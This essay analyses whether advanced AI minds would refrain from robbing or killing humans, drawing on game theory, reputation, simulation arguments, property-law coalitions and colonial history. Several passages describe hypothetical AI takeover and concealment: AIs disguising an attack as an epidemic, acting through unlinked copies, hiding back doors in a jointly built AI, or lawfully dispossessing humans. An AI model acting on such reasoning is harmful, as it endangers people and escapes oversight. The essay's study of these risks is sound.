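### Minds that can inspect each other

Advanced minds might not need to judge one another by how they treat humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty. If that proved difficult, the AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly oversee the building of another AI that they all trusted to represent them. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from one built to cheat them.

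Game theorists have modelled inspection by letting each player submit a computer program that reads the other's program before it moves. One program keeps the peace if the other is an exact copy, and preys otherwise. With the payoffs above, two minds that both submit this program get 3 each, even if they have no reputations and meet only once. A mind that submitted any other program would get at most 1, because its opponent's program would prey on it.

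Real inspection might be much less reliable. An inspector must know that the code it sees is all the code that matters, and that the mind will not rewrite itself afterwards. No general method can predict what every possible program will do, although a mind could adopt a design that is easy to check. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which starts from a 2004 version of these program games, allows for AI systems that cannot yet make their commitments credible. AI systems in the model may also refuse to learn about each other's commitments, so that the other side cannot influence them with a rigid demand. The model leaves out reputation because only two agents interact at a time.

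A mind could also test a prospective partner by simulating it. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi says that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate them in a thousand scenarios to find out whether they would commit fraud.

Inspection doesn't have to be very accurate to make the treatment of humans almost irrelevant. Suppose it gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to how a mind treats humans. Suspicion of a mind that passes is then only 1.2 percent. If that mind attacks humans, the same rates that earlier raised suspicion to 50 percent now raise it to 10 percent, well below the 37.5 percent at which peers stop dealing with it.

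On the other hand, inspection could give minds a reason to become less predatory. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an AI might do better by changing its goals and revealing the new ones to an opponent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) builds on this to challenge the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It argues that many kinds of AI might come to share some goals because this would improve their dealings with others.

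Humans would benefit only if the shared goals covered them. A mind that wanted its peers' trust could adopt an aversion to preying on peers without extending it to humans. But a peer that might someday become weak would have reason to prefer a partner averse to all predation, since a partner willing to prey on the weak could later prey on it.

An advanced mind may also have no peers. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that a single AI will dominate its competitors through an early breakthrough, or that several AIs will build one successor to represent their combined goals. Such a mind would have no dealings with peers to lose, so v would be zero.

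### Secrecy, distance and the last period

Even when peers care, the chance of ostracism, q, can be small, because they have to notice the attack, work out who did it and agree to act. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, q is 12.5 percent. Killing everyone on Earth would be hard to hide from neighbours, but an attacker might disguise it as an epidemic. Exploitation through deceit would be easier to conceal.

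*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) predicts an arms race between techniques for excluding others and ways of detecting exclusion. Advanced minds might likewise learn to behave well only where they risk being excluded. A mind that can copy itself could also attack through a copy with no known connection to it. Reputation works only if peers can connect a mind with its past actions, so they might distrust newcomers who have not yet built up a record.

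Distance weakens ostracism further, because neither news of an attack nor the response can travel faster than light. If a mind's only trading partners are 4.25 light-years away, it will feel no loss for at least 8.5 years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, this delay reduces the deterrent by about a third. If the partners are a thousand light-years away, the deterrent disappears for a mind with that discount factor, but a mind with a factor of 0.9999 would still feel about 80 percent of it.

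*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that delays between the stars may make dealings effectively one-shot, and that civilizations may be able to check each other's conduct only where their territories meet. Outsiders would then be unable to see how a mind treats baseline humans living deep inside its territory. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (2016) examined how mobility and the strength of social ties affect third-party punishment. Ostracism should deter a mind less if it can move away and find new partners.

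Reputation also fails if everyone knows when dealings will end. In the last year, the minds have no future dealings to protect, so each preys on the others. Good behaviour in the year before cannot prevent this, so each preys then as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end avoids this problem as long as another meeting remains likely enough.

Minds that do not age have no natural final year of dealing with others, but one of them could create its own by becoming so powerful that it no longer needed anyone. If there is a 10 percent chance of this each year, an annual discount factor of 0.95 falls to an effective 0.855, and future dealings are worth about 6 years' income instead of 19. A mind that is sure of overtaking its peers next year has almost nothing to lose by attacking now, unless those peers can still stop it.

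### If stronger minds might exist

The most powerful mind in a society may still be unsure whether something stronger exists elsewhere, or will exist later. Some writers argue that it should therefore treat weaker beings as it would want a stronger one to treat it. Let s be the chance that a stronger mind will learn how it behaved and treat it accordingly, and let L be what it would lose by being treated badly. Restraint is worthwhile if

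s × L > g

For the mind that collects a tenth of the Sun's output, g was about 4.5 parts in a billion. If L is everything that mind has, s needs to be only about one in 220 million. But s must be net of the possibility that a stronger mind might dislike restraint or reward the efficient use of resources. The argument therefore requires a reason to think that stronger minds would reward kindness to the weak more often than punish it.

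#### Stronger successors

The most concrete version of the reputation argument concerns minds that do not exist yet. Assadi argues that an AI that helped to rob humans once they were useless would establish a norm that useless parties can be robbed, and that better systems would eventually make that AI useless too. Podcast host Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objected that people kill pigs even though people may also face stronger minds one day. Assadi replied that animals do not observe any norm against killing, and that most people have never thought about how a future AI might judge them, whereas AI systems will know from the start that later ones will follow.

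Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more likely than others to be vegetarian, but that most of them are not. Assadi conceded that perhaps he should become vegetarian again. Few people who know the argument seem to act on it, which suggests that they do not expect a future AI to treat them according to what they ate. Advanced minds would have the same doubt about their own successors. The argument works only if each generation punishes the one before it for mistreating the weak, and fears the same from the next. A generation that knew nothing stronger could ever be built would have no reason to punish its predecessors for the sake of a norm. Those predecessors would then have no such punishment to fear, and the same reasoning could apply to each earlier generation.

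#### Distant civilizations

Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humanity is probably not alone. He defines a "cosmic host" as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations in a vast universe or in other universes, of simulators, or of a deity. Its members might uphold norms, and a newcomer could have a selfish reason to follow them if the host's treatment of it depended on its behavior. The host may influence even a region it cannot reach. If the region's inhabitants care about what happens elsewhere, the host can adjust its actions elsewhere according to its model of how they behave.

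Bostrom's draft is mainly about what kind of superintelligence humans should build, and he does not claim to know what the norms require. He allows that the host may be divided, with members pursuing conflicting goals. Norms might also give more weight to more powerful civilizations, which would be bad for weaker ones. He also notes that some selfish reasons for compliance depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed mind might lose. For example, a mind that had searched a large region and found no one would have less reason to comply.

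*What can we say about the cosmic host* bases the idea of a cosmic host on a series of assumptions, each depending on the ones before it. Some advanced civilizations must be rational, able to coordinate and concerned about distant places, and a superintelligence must be able to discover what they want. Many civilizations might be indifferent, in hiding or dormant. The essay also distinguishes norms, which last because several parties expect one another to comply, from domination, in which a stronger party imposes a rule with negligible effort. On this definition, civilizations of similar strength could develop norms for dealing with each other that left out the weak. They might also have rules about weaker life, such as the essay's example of a norm against contaminating moons that harbour it.

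#### Simulators

A mind might also suspect that its world is a simulation, run by someone who wants to see how it treats the weak. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson and notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls it "anthropic capture". The essay defends the idea against Soares, who had argued that humans could not use clever simulation arguments to make a superintelligence submit.

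Even a small chance of being in a test could give a mind reason to spare humans, unless other possibilities offset it. Suppose the mind thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in a test whose organizers will reward it for sparing humans with 1 percent of the resources it could otherwise hope to control. The expected reward is 10 parts in a billion, which is more than the 4.5 parts it would give up. If organizers who reward some incompatible behaviour are just as likely, the two possibilities cancel out. The mind might also find evidence that its world is real, such as more computing power than anyone would plausibly use for a test.

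*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* tries to close this loophole by imagining simulators who remove all evidence of the outside world, even from the mathematics and logic that the simulated minds can discover. But those minds would then also have no evidence that their simulators favour kindness. The argument works better if a mind can guess who its simulators are. Humans who had survived in another branch of history, for example, would have an obvious reason to reward minds that spared humans, provided they had the resources to do so and still wanted to run the test.

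#### Correlated decisions

The last version requires no contact, even through a simulator. If two minds reason in nearly the same way, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the other mind makes the same choice with probability r. Keeping the peace is worth 3r on average and preying is worth r + 5(1 − r), so keeping the peace is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. A mind that reasons this way might spare the weak because sparing them is evidence that stronger minds elsewhere will spare it.

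People who follow causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, reject the first step because the choice has no effect on a distant mind. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that the step also requires a strong resemblance between the two minds, and minds with different origins may reason very differently. Assadi accepted that a mind could coordinate with a partner it knew well enough to simulate, but not with one it knew nothing about, because one can imagine entities with any preferences at all. Filan replied that distant civilizations are less arbitrary, since many presumably evolved and evolution would rarely produce a wish to sabotage cooperation. Assadi thought this constrained their preferences very little.

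Even a strong correlation between advanced minds' choices might not protect baseline humans. Similar minds could all follow the rule "spare anyone who can understand this argument and act on it, and take from everyone else." Each would then be safe from stronger minds that followed the same rule, without having to spare humans. People can state the argument, but they may be unable to act on it because they can't predict an advanced mind well enough to make their choices depend on its choices.

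Competition might also eliminate minds that accept this reasoning. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that following such a decision theory can maximize an agent's expected utility, as the theory calculates it, without helping the agent acquire more resources. A mind that gave up territory in the hope of mercy from distant strangers could be outcompeted by a neighbour that kept everything it could take.

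## Shared property law and coalitions

Ostracism protects humans only if advanced minds see an attack on humans as a warning of how the attacker will treat its peers. A shared property law could establish that connection in advance. If the same rules protect everyone's property, a mind that robs humans breaks rules that other minds rely on, so they have a reason to stop it even if they care nothing for humans.

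### Hanson's retirement abroad

The economist Robin Hanson once asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted weak, stupid and short-lived ones. At a workshop that same week, experts were willing to accept very powerful robots, but mostly agreed that such robots must have the right values. Hanson (2009) disagreed with both groups, arguing in *Prefer Law to Values* that sharing law with robots matters more than their values.

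Hanson argued that someone who had to move to another country would want friends nearby, low prices and little risk of robbery or murder. They would not look for a country with short, sickly inhabitants, or choose one from a survey of national values. A retiree would want the same things but care less whether the locals needed their skills. Hanson thought humans among vastly more capable robots would be like retirees abroad. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world.

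Hanson acknowledged that immigrants who could vote might overturn the law, and that very unhappy ones might revolt. But he did not explain why the robots would keep a law shared with humans instead of one that protected only themselves. A reader added that the law would have to stop anyone from centralizing power.

### What holds a majority to the law

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* tries to explain how law could protect the weak from the strong. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Under law, a very large group commits to siding with the victim in any smaller conflict. The commitment works until members with most of the group's power abandon it together.

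Organizing such a defection is risky, because anyone the conspirators approach may report them. Suppose each recruit has a 1 percent chance of reporting the plot. A plot that needs 500 recruits has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs only two has a 98 percent chance. Humans would therefore be safer among millions of powerful minds than among three, even if each mind's advantage over a human were the same in both cases.

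Looting also sets a precedent. The looters end up in a smaller group that has just shown that looting works, and some of them may be the next victims. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the looters divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each looter's wealth is then multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − h). If taking part adds a probability q of later losing everything, a looter that cares only about its expected wealth comes out ahead if

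(1 − q) ÷ (1 − h) > 1

This simplifies to q < h. If humans own 1 percent of all wealth, an added risk of 1 percent cancels the gain, even without counting losses from fighting. If humans own 60 percent, the looter should accept any added risk below 60 percent. So the precedent protects humans least at the start, when they own nearly everything, and more as their share shrinks.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that ordinary experience is weak evidence that law is what protects groups from being robbed. The right-handed majority doesn't rob left-handed people, but compassion could explain that as well as law does. A better test is how societies treat people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. The essay guesses that even these people usually fare much better than they would without law, but it gives no data.

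### Growing old and becoming obsolete

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, compared future humans to the elderly. Younger people could easily overpower everyone over 80 and take their savings. Barnett argued that societies do not do this partly because everyone else would wonder who was next. AI systems also age, in that newer ones make them obsolete, so they have the selfish reason for restraint that Assadi described. Barnett added that minds far better than humans at earning money could become rich lawfully and would gain little by weakening the rules that protected their wealth.

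The comparison with retirees is imperfect because many people love their parents and grandparents. Assadi chose not to rely much on it because humans have very particular norms about the old. Everyone who lives long enough also grows old, whereas an AI might avoid becoming obsolete by upgrading endlessly. In the AXRP interview, Assadi answered that humans might then be able to upgrade themselves too. Filan expected upgrading humans to be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade and brains did not evolve to be.

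One critic of Barnett suggested that technology might eventually stop improving. AI systems could then foresee whether robbing humans would ever cause them trouble, and might conclude that it would not. Another critic imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of being caught. If it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would still be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. The chance of detection would have to exceed 50 percent to deter the AI, however much it valued property law in general.

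### Alaska

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own property, so that they would lose a great deal if property law collapsed. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal, but Assadi does not assume that AI systems will want to hire humans. In his version, humans could live entirely on rent and dividends.

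Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war if Alaskans resisted. Each of the roughly 340 million other Americans would get about $3,000. Assadi thinks sympathy for Alaskans helps prevent this, but that fear of the consequences matters more. People elsewhere would no longer trust that their property was safe, and would work and invest less.

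He supports this with Russia's War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest fell by 40 percent, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. Robbing people who produce nothing would reduce output only if it frightened the people who do produce something.

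Filan doubted that it would frighten AI systems that still did useful work, because they might see an obvious rule to cut out only those who contributed nothing. Assadi replied that most of these systems would eventually be obsolete too.

Assadi thought that even the very best systems, which might never become obsolete, could fear a general strike by the weaker ones. In an example he and Filan discussed, the best systems make up 60 percent of the workforce and the weaker ones 40 percent. Suppose the weaker systems earn 40 out of a total income of 100, and human property yields 1. If confiscating that property made the weaker systems demand 2.5 percent more pay to cover the new risk, the raise would total 1 and cancel the gain.

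The strongest systems could respond by also robbing the weaker ones. Filan pointed out that robbing them would be more tempting than invading Alaska, because the stronger systems could run copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy themselves and leave nothing to steal. Filan expected owners to protect computers better as they became more valuable. Neither had much evidence, and the threat works only if the weaker systems can carry it out before the stronger ones disarm them.

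### Why nobody robs the shortest tenth

The tallest 90 percent of people do not kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent. Bostrom took this as a sign that a well-organized society can survive even if it contains many possible coalitions strong enough to destroy everyone else.

Precedent helps explain why the tallest 90 percent of people do not form a coalition to expel the shortest tenth. If they did, people between the 10th and 19th percentiles would become the new shortest tenth. If the expulsions continued in the same way, a person of median height would be expelled in the seventh round. Ten percent is not a natural place to stop, so many of the people needed for the first expulsion have reason to refuse.

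Height is an easy case, however, because short people are about as useful and as well armed as tall people, they belong to the same families, and height varies along a continuum. Bostrom expected enhancement to produce a continuum too. If it did, nobody could be sure where the robbery would end. But if a wide gap separated baseline humans from everyone else, advanced minds could rob the humans and reasonably expect the robbery to stop there.

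*Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats an obvious dividing line between stronger and weaker groups as the main danger, because minds on the stronger side would expect one another to join in robbing the weaker side and so would fear punishment less. They would also see the robbery as a special case and worry less about setting a precedent. The essay suggests that a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations would obscure the line, and warns that separate laws for humans and machines would sharpen it.

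### Powers of 3, 4 and 5

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin formally modeled the fear of being expelled next in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, a sufficiently powerful group can expel everyone else, and no outside authority enforces promises among those who remain. Each member wants a larger share but refuses to join an expulsion that it foresees would lead to its own.

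Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half the total power can expel the rest. The total is 12, so no member can expel the others alone, but any two can expel the third.

| Members who act together | Combined power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 5 expels 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 expels 4 |

Once two members are left, the stronger has more than half of their combined power and can expel the weaker. The weaker member of each pair foresees this and refuses to help expel the third member, so all three stay. Even the member with a power of 3 is safe, although the other two together have three times as much power.

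If a fourth member with a power of 0.1 is added to represent baseline humans, the original three hold 12 out of 12.1 and can expel the newcomer. None of them has to fear being expelled next, because the three are stable without it. So the reasoning that protects the member with a power of 3 does not protect the humans.

A member is safe when the others need it to protect them from one another, so greater strength would not necessarily save a fourth member. If its power were 10, the other three could still expel it, because their combined power of 12 would be more than half of the total of 22.

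Humans could be in this position if there were only two advanced minds. Suppose the minds have powers of 4 and 5. If humans have 0.1, the stronger mind holds more than half of the total and can expel everybody else. If humans have 1.5, the total is 10.5 and no one can expel the others alone. The weaker mind would then refuse to help expel the humans, because the stronger mind could expel it next. In this example, humans need a power of more than 1, the gap between the two minds.

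Acemoglu and his co-authors were writing about human regimes, and their model leaves out a good deal that applies to advanced minds. Its members know exactly how powerful they are, but real minds might be unsure of their rank and might expect it to change. If the member with a power of 5 grew to 7.5, it could expel the other two on its own. Members who foresaw this might want a rule against all expulsions, and might fear that an exception for humans would weaken it.

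A society with thousands of minds that differ in ability by small steps might also have no obvious group that could expel the rest and then stop expelling members. Some coalitions might include both humans and advanced minds, such as a company with human shareholders and AI managers. A mind in such a coalition could not attack humans in general without robbing its own partners. The four-member example therefore shows that robbing the weakest need not endanger anyone else, but it does not show that advanced minds could usually do so safely.

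### Three other places to draw the line

Assadi regards secure property as a focal point but accepts that advanced minds might settle on a different one. They might recognize property rights only for a single superintelligence, only for entities with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only for AI systems.

A single superintelligence could ignore everyone else's property if it pulled far enough ahead, and Assadi agrees that property law would not restrain it. He assesses this risk using r, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's measure of how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When AI systems do the research, more efficient software also means more research, so progress accelerates into an explosion if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI development, though he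 says the available estimates are extremely noisy. He expects r to be lower if AI systems have to improve themselves with a fixed supply of chips and produce all their own data, and he puts the chance of an explosion under those conditions at 5 to 10 percent.

Minds that coordinated perfectly would not need property law among themselves, so they could abolish it for humans without losing anything. Assadi doubts that they would coordinate so well, because even fully rational parties face problems of private information and commitment. If two AI systems jointly built a third to enforce their agreement, one of them might hide a back door in it.

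Filan suggested that humans might be unable to take part in the institutions advanced minds invent, just as ants cannot understand wages. Assadi answered that a man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon does not seize his ice cream. Assadi concluded that people can keep the kinds of property they understand, provided both sides began in the same legal system.

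But courts and police stronger than Amazon also protect the ice cream seller. Humans would need comparable protection, stronger than any alliance of minds that wanted to rob them. Barnett expected AI systems themselves to enforce laws descended from today's. They would then have to keep choosing to enforce those laws for humans, which is the behaviour the argument is supposed to explain.

Considering a rule that only AI systems may own property, Assadi asks why the world would divide between humans and AI systems when alliances could include both. He notes that most natural divisions between people do not lead to war. He thinks that denying AI systems any rights would make this division more likely, because it would give them all a common grievance against humans.

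He is confident largely because he expects gradual change. When he last revised the essay, in January 2026, AI systems were better than almost all professional programmers at competitive programming but could not fully replace junior developers. He infers from these uneven abilities that AI systems will work alongside humans for a long time, accumulate property under human law, and be "stuck with" a descendant of that law when human labour becomes worthless.

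This argument explains how AI systems might come to rely on property law better than it explains why they would let the law keep protecting humans. A mind with large savings could want to keep every existing rule except the ones that protect humans. The unevenness of AI abilities in early 2026 is also weak evidence of how long the mixed period will last. If it lasts only a few years, AI systems will have less time to acquire property that they would be afraid to lose.

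Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which the first AI to seize human property would make other seizures more likely. If each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some, the chance of at least one seizure would be 63 percent with 200 independent systems and above 99 percent with 1,000. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that other AI systems might punish the first offender to protect the law. Overall, he put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AI systems received property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

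### A city owned by mice

On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would lack the leverage to enforce such an arrangement. They imagine a city whose laws give ordinary mice most of the property and all of the big decisions. The mice choose between policies by running over a board with the options written on it, and the law requires the human residents to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all of the real power, because the city starts so far from equilibrium, but they do not claim to know when the system would fall or what would replace it.

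This is convincing about who would control the city, but less so about whether the mice would keep anything. Babies sometimes inherit fortunes they cannot manage or defend, and trustees generally look after the money because courts punish those who steal it. But judges were once babies and may have children, so this protection may depend on sympathies that an advanced mind would lack.

The mice are also in danger because they own so much. If they owned only a small park, the residents would gain little by taking it, and even a slight fear of setting a precedent might stop them. Assadi expects humans to end up as minority owners, because AI systems will earn higher wages and invest them. But humans would first have to get through the period in which they still owned most of the wealth.

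### Losing property lawfully

If humans did get through it, the law could remain in force while they lost most of their influence. Suppose humans start with 100 times as much wealth as AIs, and that after spending, human wealth grows by 3 percent a year and AI wealth by 10 percent. AI wealth would match human wealth after about 70 years, and after 140 years humans would own only about 1 percent of the total. They would still be more than 60 times as rich as when they started, and nobody would have stolen from them. Assadi sees no reason for humans to fight a war over this.

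A falling share matters more for things that stay scarce, such as land on Earth. Suppose a family earns $50,000 a year and owns a home worth $500,000. A 1 percent property tax takes $5,000 a year, or a tenth of their income. If advanced minds bid up the price of land until the home is worth $10 million, the tax rises to $100,000, twice the family's income. They would have to borrow or sell, and if they sold, the fortune they received might not buy another home nearby.

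Advanced minds could also change the law by voting, as Hanson feared immigrants might. If uploads or AI systems had the vote and could copy themselves, a million of them doubling every year would outnumber eight billion humans in 13 years. They could then tax the wealth of people who did not work. A tax of 2 percent a year would halve a fortune in about 34 years if its owner spent all the income it produced. Obsolete AI systems living on their savings would have reason to oppose a tax on all idle owners, but not one on biological owners alone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* observes that in existing societies, a majority can quietly take from a minority in the name of justice but finds it harder to abandon the pretense of justice altogether.

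Humans could lose influence without any hostile vote. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. Governments depend on people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and a loss of influence in one area can speed up losses in others. Each step can be legal, and humans may take many of them themselves because using AI is profitable.

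Retired people show that the state can treat a group well after its members stop working. But retired people vote, and they have working relatives who care about them and expect to retire too. Unaugmented humans would have no such relatives unless some advanced minds, perhaps uploads or enhanced people, still regarded them as family.

An advanced mind would risk little by dispossessing humans lawfully, since it would not have to fight or break any rule that its peers rely on. Lawful dispossession could even make robbery less likely, because the gain from robbing humans shrinks along with their share of all wealth. But humans would also have less and less say in whether the law kept protecting what they had left.

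## The historical record of unequal societies

The United States acquired most of its territory from peoples who grew steadily weaker relative to it. According to the Hoover Institution, it made about 375 treaties with Native American nations from 1778 onwards, and none ended well for those nations. It bought some of the land, took some by war, and acquired much of it through purchases it could have enforced by war.

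### When settlers bought land and when they seized it

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) examines why settlers bought land from Indians in some periods and fought for it in others. When the two groups claimed the same land, they could bargain or fight, and the choice depended on how difficult and damaging each would be. Better weapons made fighting easier and less damaging for the side that had them. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, bargaining was easier where a tribe had clear land rights that its neighbours recognized. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* applies the same reasoning to wars among the tribes.

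The journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, writes that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade between 1790 and 1840, that battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and that after the Civil War battles soared while treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics, in its own *Raid or Trade?*, puts the turning point at about 1830.

Anderson and McChesney attributed the change to costs. Most eastern tribes farmed and had well-defined land rights, while the Plains nations followed bison herds and found their claims harder to enforce. Fighting also became cheaper. Birzer (2017), discussing a later book by Anderson in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS*, notes that better communications helped the government coordinate attacks. Above all, a standing army replaced local militias, and its officers depended on war for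 their careers and budgets. In 1866 General William Sherman complained that he did not see how to "make a decent excuse for an Indian war".

The army also changed who paid for the fighting. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an essay that blames the government for most frontier violence, stresses that settlers and railway companies could now pass the cost to everyone else. Suppose a valley is worth 100 to some settlers, who can buy it for 40 or seize it at a cost of 60. If they have to do the fighting themselves, they will buy. If a national army fights for them and they pay a tenth of the cost in taxes, seizure costs them only 6. They will then call for troops, even though seizure costs the country 20 more than buying would. C in the attack condition is therefore the cost to whoever decides on the attack. A society of advanced minds might rob humans even at a loss to itself, if the minds that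 profited could pass the cost to others.

Thomas Jefferson made a similar calculation in 1792. He wrote that a war on behalf of a few intruding settlers would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth, so it would be cheaper, and more just, to send troops against the settlers. By the 1850s, California's senators had reached the opposite conclusion. More than 100 Indian nations there had signed treaties in 1851, ceding about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost their land without payment. Senator John Weller of California explained that some of the reservations contained minerals and that the whole army could not have kept miners out.

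But the standing army is probably not the main explanation. The United States had kept regular troops since the 1780s, and it enlarged the army partly because it was fighting more, so the causation may run in both directions. Much else changed too. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, railways crossed the Plains, and Indigenous nations could no longer ally with the French or British against the Americans. In California, militias and vigilantes killed thousands of Indigenous people, more than the army did, and Congress later reimbursed the state for much of the militias' cost. The reimbursement fits the argument about who pays, but the killings are hard to reconcile with the claim that militias encouraged peace.

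Settlers also served as a cheap substitute for soldiers. Murtazashvili notes that the government gave away land in 160-acre plots partly to reduce the cost of policing the borderlands by filling them with settlers.

### Treaties made under threat

A count of treaties overstates how much of this was trade. Wood (1992) studied the treaties' terms in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid. Arthur Spirling analyzed the treaties' wording in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012) and found that they grew harsher over the nineteenth century. Bargaining models predict that a side will get worse terms as its prospects in war decline.

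By the twentieth century, the United States had paid some $800 million for Indian lands. That is about 42 cents an acre over the roughly 1.9 billion acres of the 48 adjoining states, a third of the $1.25 minimum the government charged settlers for land from 1820. In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, and the government then did not pay what it owed. When the Santee's crops failed in 1862, they tried to take the land back by force. The army defeated them within weeks, and the government hanged 38 of its prisoners.

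The end of treaty-making with Native American tribes in 1871 is also a poor measure of hostility. Congress ended it by adding one line to a spending bill, partly because the House objected to funding agreements that only the Senate could approve. Afterwards the government took land by executive order and statute.

### Four colonial cases

Assadi uses colonial history to argue that even conquerors seldom take everything, and that some of the worst seizures were mistakes by the conquerors' own standards. One of his examples is the removal of the Cherokee. Jefferson had encouraged eastern tribes to take up modern farming, expecting that they would then need less land and could give up the rest without harm. The Cherokee adopted modern farming, and by the late 1820s they also had a newspaper and a written constitution. President Andrew Jackson decided to remove them anyway, which Assadi blames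 on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white intruders out. He thinks the removal made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and made the Indian Wars worse.

The Cherokee shared a legal order with the people who dispossessed them. Treaties with the United States guaranteed their land, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Prospectors had found gold on the land, and Georgia ignored the ruling. President Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 a small group without authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty that gave up the land for $5 million and territory in present-day Oklahoma. In 1838 the army forced out those who had refused to leave. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. Moral opposition among Americans had nearly prevented removal, since the law authorizing it passed the House by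 only 102 votes to 97, but no foreign power intervened.

Assadi's general argument predicts that white Americans would have feared for their own property, but few seem to have, presumably because they expected the seizures to be limited by race. His point about the cost of distrust has more support. The Seminoles of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842, and the war cost the United States an estimated $30 million or more, roughly a year of federal spending. The value of the land also mattered. In Michigan, where fewer settlers wanted the land, only 651 of about 8,000 Indigenous people moved west.

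Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total seizure that served the conquerors' interests. He writes that the islanders had lost most of their technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia, and that the British could not negotiate with them because they had no authorities. The historical record does not support the claim about negotiation. The Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists in the war of the 1820s and early 1830s. In 1830 the colony spent about half a year's revenue on a line of some 2,200 men to sweep them out of the settled districts. The men captured two people. The next year a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded the main groups still fighting to lay down their arms. The governor, George Arthur, later called it a great oversight that the first colonists had not made a treaty.

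Under British law the Tasmanians were subjects of the Crown, but the colony's courts did not punish settlers for killing them. The Colonial Office warned in 1830 that the Tasmanians' extinction would leave an indelible stain on Britain's reputation, yet it imposed no penalty. Settlers took the whole island. About 200 survivors went into exile on Flinders Island, where most died. Descendants of Tasmanian women who had lived with sealers and settlers survive today, although Assadi says that the Tasmanians died out.

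In India, the British mainly took taxes rather than land. The East India Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's land revenue in 1765, and used Indian taxes to pay for the army that conquered much of the rest of India. Most farmers stayed where they were, and hundreds of princes kept internal control of about two-fifths of the territory until independence. This did not make Indians safe, since the Company went on collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed millions.

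Even so, India supports Assadi's argument better than the American cases do. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company annexed several allied states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. In 1856 it annexed Awadh, whose ruler was still alive and had a treaty with it. The Company's Indian soldiers, who far outnumbered its British troops, began a rebellion in 1857, and Awadh became one of its centres. Britain won, but the Company lost its power to the Crown, which promised the princes that it would annex no more territory. Taking one ally's land had alarmed other Indians, who were able to retaliate.

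The Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru looted treasure and then lived on the labour and tribute of communities that kept much of their farmland. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and the most important, the Tlaxcalans, gained lasting privileges. Indigenous communities also sued in Spanish courts, sometimes successfully.

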